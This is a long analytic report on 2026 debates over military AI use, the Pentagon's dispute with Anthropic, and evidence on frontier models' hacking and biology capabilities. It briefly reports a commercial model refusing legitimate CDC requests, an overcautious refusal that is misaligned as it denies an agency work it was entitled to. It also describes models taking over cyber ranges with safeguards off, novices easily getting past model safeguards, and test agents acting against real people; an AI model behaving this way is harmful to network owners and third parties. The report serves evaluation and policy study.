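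The department changed its procedures accordingly. A new Barrier Removal Board was to meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law that slowed the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department had also just launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its 3 million personnel access to leading models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thought the department had used too little AI in the past. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary from the National Defense University, saw the push as changing who holds decision-making authority as well as the tools.

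The argument for this haste is serious. Armed forces learn to use a technology by using it, and a force that waits for a nearly perfect system will face an opponent with years of practice. Existing methods also fail, since tired analysts miss things and commanders act on bad information, so an imperfect model should be compared with the imperfect people and software it would assist. And a country's restraint protects it only if its rivals are restrained too, which an official cannot assume.

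But the argument depends on what the model is doing. An analyst may catch a mistake in a model's summary of intelligence reports, but there may be no chance to correct the error if an unsupervised weapon selects and attacks the wrong target. Hegseth's memorandum also required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", without the distinction between these two cases that Anthropic wanted.

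### What Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", and the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk before the dispute.

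In the autumn of 2025, while negotiating the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei (2026) gave the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly about reliability. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said today's leading models were too unreliable to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. Anthropic had offered to do research with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In a January email to Michael, Amodei had said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail,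 and was not second-guessing military expertise.

The objection to mass surveillance was mainly about law and liberty. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and going through millions of them by hand is impractical. Amodei argued that AI could combine them automatically into a full picture of anyone's life, and that existing law was not written to deal with this. Anthropic also had the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

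A promise to use the models lawfully could not resolve either objection, because a legal weapon can still be unreliable, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that too much of it was legal.

### How the Pentagon replied

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who did not raise such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other,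 since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Amodei said no American company had ever been given this type of label before. The designation letters were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company told customers that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

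Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that the company's leaders had stated in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If that account is right, it is the Pentagon's best point, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a software company to answer the phone.

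Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a secret operation abroad. Media reports linked it to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the question made officials wonder whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The government also told the court that the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the CDC in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody at the CDC appears to have suspected malice, but the example is still relevant to officials because restrictions written for the public had obstructed a government agency's work.

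The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who should decide. Hegseth did not tell Amodei that Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon without supervision, and an official could agree that it wasn't and still insist that the military should make that judgment. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about the models' reliability and better evidence of how each side sees control. Anthropic sees a limit set by the builder as a safeguard, while the Pentagon sees it as something that could fail in a war.

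### Where the dispute stands

Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation made under the older law and the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The judge, Rita Lin, concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them. She noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

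On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court applied a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product so that it fails to function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a technology blog's detailed account of the opinion, the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that motives were irrelevant under this law. On the point about delivered models, the majority answered that Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever. In the opinion, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations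 to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor who openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts differed mainly over what the two laws count as a risk, and the appeals court said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Neither court decided whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons. The appeals court had also been wary of interfering from the start. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having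 judges manage military technology during an active conflict.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and by late November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that the Pentagon had already moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September.

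The people who build these models, at Anthropic and elsewhere, were more worried than the officials buying them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. But former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in its support, as did a separate group of former senior national security officials. Serving officials were divided too. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklisting of Anthropic after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

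### Measuring risk against a rival

An official who wants to keep Mythos away from other countries and an official who wants Claude in every command post are both asking how a model changes their country's position relative to its rivals. They see a powerful model as a threat if a rival has it and an advantage if only their own side does. Even a sensible restriction on their own side puts it at a disadvantage if the rival ignores it. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. An official who accepts that judgment can both fear AI and want to adopt it quickly.

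Practitioners usually judge a system by whether it works and what happens when it fails. Suppose a new model lets both the United States and a rival find twice as many software flaws. A person defending a hospital's network is worse off until those flaws are patched, whichever country is ahead. A military planner may think little has changed, because both sides gained equally, but would worry much more if only the rival had the model.

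Comparing positions in this way is reasonable when the danger is losing a war or being spied on. It also explains why the White House could take Mythos seriously and still shorten the government's testing window, since every extra week of testing delays American companies but not Chinese ones. It works less well for harms that do not depend on who is ahead. An engineered virus would spread across borders. A weapon that misidentifies friendly troops as the enemy kills them even if the enemy's weapons are worse. When Amodei objected to mass surveillance, he wanted to protect Americans from their own government, which a lead over China would not do.

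## Whether cyber test results turn into attacks

Practitioners and officials often cite the same hacking tests to support opposite conclusions. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over one of the institute's simulated company networks from start to finish. Someone worried by the result could point out that no model had done this before, and a sceptic could correctly reply that nobody had been defending the network. Much of the argument since then has been about how much the lack of defenders matters.

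### What AISI tested in April

AISI used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, which tests one skill at a time, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network where an attacker has to chain many steps together. AISI's range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step takeover that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

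The range was easier to attack than a real company's network. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers before reaching that equipment.

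The test probably understated the model's abilities in one respect. AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

The test measured what a model could do working alone, and AISI's labels, such as "apprentice", described how hard the challenges were. CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos* took the results to mean that Mythos had narrowed the gap between amateur and mid-level hackers, but measuring how much Mythos helps an amateur would require an experiment with amateur participants.

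### Later results

AISI's April figures were out of date within weeks. The table gives the range results AISI has reported since then, some jointly with its American counterpart.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
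| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By May the newer version of Mythos was solving the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the full extent of its ability.

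Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matters because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It was much weaker than the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the leading models. On a separate test of exploit writing, it achieved the most serious result in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. But it did finish The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

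An earlier AISI study found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Judging by Kimi K3, they repeated part of it quickly but lagged on exploits.

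In September the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Mythos could take full control of the network from outside without a stolen login. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen gave it a harness designed for attacks. Practitioners had said in May that Mythos was hard to use without a good harness, which was reassuring as long as harnesses were scarce. The Booz Allen result is less reassuring because it suggests that a good harness can make up for a much weaker model.

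Booz Allen also found that nearly every model could exploit a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of production software. Yet the firm wrote that Mythos understood the real flaw well enough to exploit it, and it did not reconcile the two statements. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it gains if its readers are worried.

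The most important result came on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed its design. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time they completed a run. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

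Zero Energy still differs from a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The machines ran automated protection, but there was no human or AI security team to respond.

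The last caveat, that nobody was defending the simulated network, is the one practitioners should now press. In April a sceptic could also say that the network had no defences, but by December that was no longer accurate. A security team might well notice an intruder that takes 15 hours, and could then cut off its access. No AISI result yet shows how often that would happen or how a model would respond. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* treats the result as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risk, which seems right for the many organisations with nobody monitoring their networks at night.

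### Why the number of known flaws rose

Cyber ranges are simulations, but a June 2026 review by Epoch AI also looked at real software. To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

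Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 major organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with the surge in spending from Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme. A company that pays for three times as much searching will probably find more flaws even if the searcher is no better. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an older model and Mythos the same code and budget.

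Two users of Mythos reported very different results. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and its code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in it and reported four others that turned out to be false. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw "no evidence" that Mythos did better than the tools he had used before. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*.

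Both results can be true because how many bugs a search finds depends on how many earlier searches missed. Stenberg's curl project had already run several AI scanners over its code, so most of the flaws that a model could find were gone. Palo Alto Networks had many products and many undiscovered bugs. Its figure also reflects a concentrated effort with several models, and about 30% of the models' initial reports were false. We can't tell from either result how much Mythos in particular contributed. The curl result comes closer because other AI tools had already checked the code, and it suggests that Mythos added little on clean code.

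If this explanation is right, other well-maintained software should eventually resemble curl. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, expects this. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Talos compared the current surge in discovered flaws with discoveries of an older type of programming error, which was first recognised in 2000. Those discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined. AI models have so far found only familiar kinds of flaw, all in old code, so Talos expects the surge to level off. Even if it does, devices that nobody updates will remain exposed to every published flaw they contain.

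### What attackers did with them

Software makers have had to fix far more flaws since the spring, but attackers have exploited few of the new ones. Microsoft used to publish fixes for about 100 flaws a month. CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft published fixes for 206 in June and a record 622 in July, and Talos counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October. At the time of Talos's counts, attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Over a year, the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 105%, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited rose by 37%.

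VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar gap. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of vulnerabilities published grew by 45%. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published vulnerabilities, one of which attackers had used. He called the danger "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he thought it was real and worth watching.

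These counts depend heavily on who is counting. For the same six months in which VulnCheck found 495 exploited flaws, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 and puts the US government's list at 82. Comparing one source with itself over time is therefore safer than comparing sources. The counts also measure flaws rather than victims. The campaign that GreyNoise investigated at the end of August compromised 395 organisations, yet it would add only two entries to such a list. Attacks could therefore increase sharply with little change in the counts.

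The evidence on speed is also mixed. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its use in attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. But the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication, about 200, was similar to the two previous years. The share already under attack by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, whereas a surge in AI-discovered zero-days would have raised it.

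Figures for the third quarter look worse. The security firm Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In its data, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The gap between Rapid7's three days and VulnCheck's 80 is not evidence of a sudden drop, because the firms cover different sets of flaws, but three days is still very little time to install an update. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

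Rapid7 found AI use in only 8% of the incidents it tracked. The true share may be higher, since investigators see what an intruder did but may not be able to tell which tools the intruder used.

### The incidents of 2026

In May, Google reported that a cybercrime group had used AI to find a zero-day vulnerability and planned to exploit it widely. This was the closest match to what officials had feared in April. Most later incidents looked different. Booz Allen describes a July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as the first attack outside a laboratory in which a model completed every stage.

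Some of the summer's intrusions happened during security tests rather than criminal attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during such tests, mostly by basic means. Agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took sustained action against real people, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by October. These cases fit badly into the usual formula for risk, in which a threat is somebody who intends harm, because none of the testers intended any.

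Criminal use became more obvious in the autumn, with the GreyNoise campaign and the attacks on South Korean banks. In October someone breached the European Commission, reportedly with an AI hacking tool called Artex. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the tool. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

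Three weeks earlier, British officials were saying experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mainly using AI on old weaknesses, which is what the NCSC described. It said none of the weaknesses were new and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The tools were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might not be.

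### Which forecasts held

The NCSC's warning in April of a coming wave of urgent updates was the most accurate. Within six months, Microsoft was fixing about 14 times as many flaws as it used to. Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, were struggling to keep up with the reports they received.

The SANS briefing that same month forecast that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who could find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. This has not generally happened so far. Defenders have had far too many flaws to fix, but attackers have used only a few of them. Some organisations were overwhelmed, including the schools hit in August, and the speeds Rapid7 reported suggest that others could be.

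In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Attacks increased within months, but hacking had not changed enough by December to justify the word "transform". The alliance was still closer on timing than people who expected no visible effect. Garrity's verdict of "overhyped" was fair given data that ended in June, but events in the autumn made it look premature.

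Practitioners more accurately predicted how the attacks would happen. They had argued that attackers already had enough flaws to exploit, and almost everything the NCSC saw in the autumn relied on existing weaknesses. The damage came mainly from cheaper models that let more people exploit known flaws, whereas the official warnings in April had centred on a model that could find thousands of hidden ones.

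It is too early to judge other forecasts. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November that cyber incidents in Britain could soon increase on a scale never seen before (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In its *Cyber chief* announcement that month, the NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Booz Allen expected most of the 18 models it tested to reach Mythos's level within six months, or by about March 2027.

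### Prevented, unlikely or late

The wave of attacks using newly discovered zero-days has not arrived. Project Glasswing's members may have prevented it by fixing the flaws first. It may never have been likely, because criminals had easier options. Or it may be late, since attackers often take months to start using a flaw. A warning that prompts people to defend themselves is hard to judge afterwards, because all three cases would produce a quiet year.

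The most useful missing number is how often attackers would have found the same flaws on their own. Suppose defenders fix 1,000 flaws unknown to anyone else. If attackers would have found 2% of them within six months, the fixes prevented up to 20 zero-days, but if the rate was 0.1%, they prevented at most one. VulnCheck's figures imply that in the first half of 2026, attackers were exploiting about 116 flaws by the day the flaws were published. Another 20 would have been a noticeable increase, but one more would not.

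With a dated record of every flaw that defenders found privately, researchers could estimate what share turned up in attacks, or in tools recovered from attackers, before a fix came out. In May, Anthropic launched a public ledger of its findings. But when Garrity wrote, the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries, and more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines without any update.

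VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real machines left deliberately vulnerable, and records who attacks them. Nobody patches these machines, so the attacks give some idea of what criminals would attempt if nobody had patched. The decoys recorded attacks using the one Glasswing flaw known to have been exploited. VulnCheck had no evidence from any source that attackers had used the other 125. This counts against the idea that criminals were about to use these flaws and that only patching stopped them. The evidence is limited because the decoys recorded attacks using only 61 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck knew had been exploited, and some of the Glasswing flaws had not been public for long.

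Comparing organisations would also help, because Anthropic widened access to its strongest models in stages. If early access prevented harm, companies that got it early should have had fewer serious breaches than similar companies that got it late. But the first partners included some of the best-defended companies in the world, which might have had fewer breaches anyway. The comparison would also miss part of the benefit, since a flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows protects its customers whether or not they joined the project.

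The evidence so far favours the view that a flood of criminal zero-day attacks was never likely in 2026. Criminals attacked unpatched software and poorly protected systems, which were available all year. Project Glasswing could have prevented little of that. This evidence is much less informative about spies, because a foreign intelligence service has more reason to use a zero-day quietly against a few targets, and neither a decoy nor a public list is likely to record it quickly.

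## Whether biology test results turn into laboratory ability

In hacking, people can compare a model's test scores with a record of real cyberattacks. Biological attacks have been too rare for that, so researchers have run experiments in which some people get AI models and others get only the internet. Novices with models did far better than novices without them on computer-based tasks, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit, even though its models were about the same age as those used for the computer-based tasks.

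### What the virology test measures

Richard Moulange's main evidence that models are acquiring tacit knowledge was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 multiple-choice questions. Many contain images, and many come from practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments. The test's writers avoided questions that anyone could answer with a quick web search.

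To compare models with people, the researchers gave virologists questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same test. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, did better than 53% of the experts, and its o3, from April 2025, did better than about 95%.

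The experts' average score of 22% is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the true ones and none of the false ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Someone who is right 85% of the time will score about 44%, close to what the best model of early 2025 achieved. A model can therefore double the experts' score by being right about each statement somewhat more often.

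Each question also describes the problem and lists possible answers, but someone working in a laboratory has to notice the problem first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, therefore treats the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

AI Frontiers drew a much bolder conclusion, that public models with these skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It argued that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes used to have the skills, and that hundreds of millions of people could now get them from a model. That argument holds only if a model's test score carries over to the ability of the person using it.

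### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested that with 57 novices and eight sets of difficult biology tasks, all of which people could do at a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one longer task, with or without AI. People working without AI could search the web but could not use search engines' AI summaries. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

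Models raised the novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure compares odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

Novices scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test without models and 28% with them, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices with models also outscored experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. Experts did better on the third, a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. Most novices with models reported little trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

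But models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, almost twice as much as novices with models. The novices were also overconfident. When those using models said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a written test could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

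One long virology task showed no benefit from AI. The organisers had given every participant the key research paper, so models may usually help partly by finding the right source. The task also had technical faults, which make its result less reliable. More generally, only ten people did the written tests, and everyone knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

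UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar result in December 2025. Non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute tested some AI-generated plans in a laboratory to check its scoring, but the 4.7 refers to writing a plan, not carrying it out.

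Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also reports internal studies in which novices with access to models succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this work. Without a comparison group, such successes would not show that the models helped, because some novices succeed without AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people from the Boston area in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The organisers had switched off the models' filters that block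 dangerous questions.

Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot copy itself. Together these stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

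| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Only four people with models and five with internet access alone completed all three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet-only rate is treated as exact, that interval corresponds to a true success rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%.

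The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40% of the people with models would succeed, which would have been about 31 people instead of the four who did. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Because so few people in either group finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

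Participants with models did better on most of the other measures. They grew cells successfully about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, the team compared several tasks in two ways, so one significant result could be due to chance.

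After the trial, the team pooled results across tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The probability that models helped at all was roughly 85%.

The group without models also did better at growing human cells than one might expect from the practitioners' argument. More than half succeeded, although people normally learn this from a mentor. But the trial left out much of what a real project would involve. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, join the tasks into one continuous process or hide what they were doing.

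Other hands-on studies are rare, and Hong and colleagues note that they have been small, short or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no bench experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. The pilot had about ten participants, too few to detect a moderate effect.

### Why the models helped so little

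Poor hands-on skill is one explanation for the trial's result, but the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND.

In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. Choosing takes no manual skill, so models should have been able to help. By the original count, 56 people with models requested the right pieces but only 12 finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. On closer inspection, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those instead. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

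If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, Hong and colleagues' trial can't be treated as a test of tacit knowledge alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. SecureBio had already taken a position in this argument nine days earlier, when Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience there, they argued that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They are practitioners too, and disagree with those who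 find the difficulty of bench work reassuring.

Better models may not solve the rest of the problem. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for analysis, and that people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

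### How far models have moved

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, but newer computer-based tests suggest that models still do worse as tasks become more like real research. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 26% to 46% when the testers made an older set of biology tasks more realistic, for example by asking for open answers.

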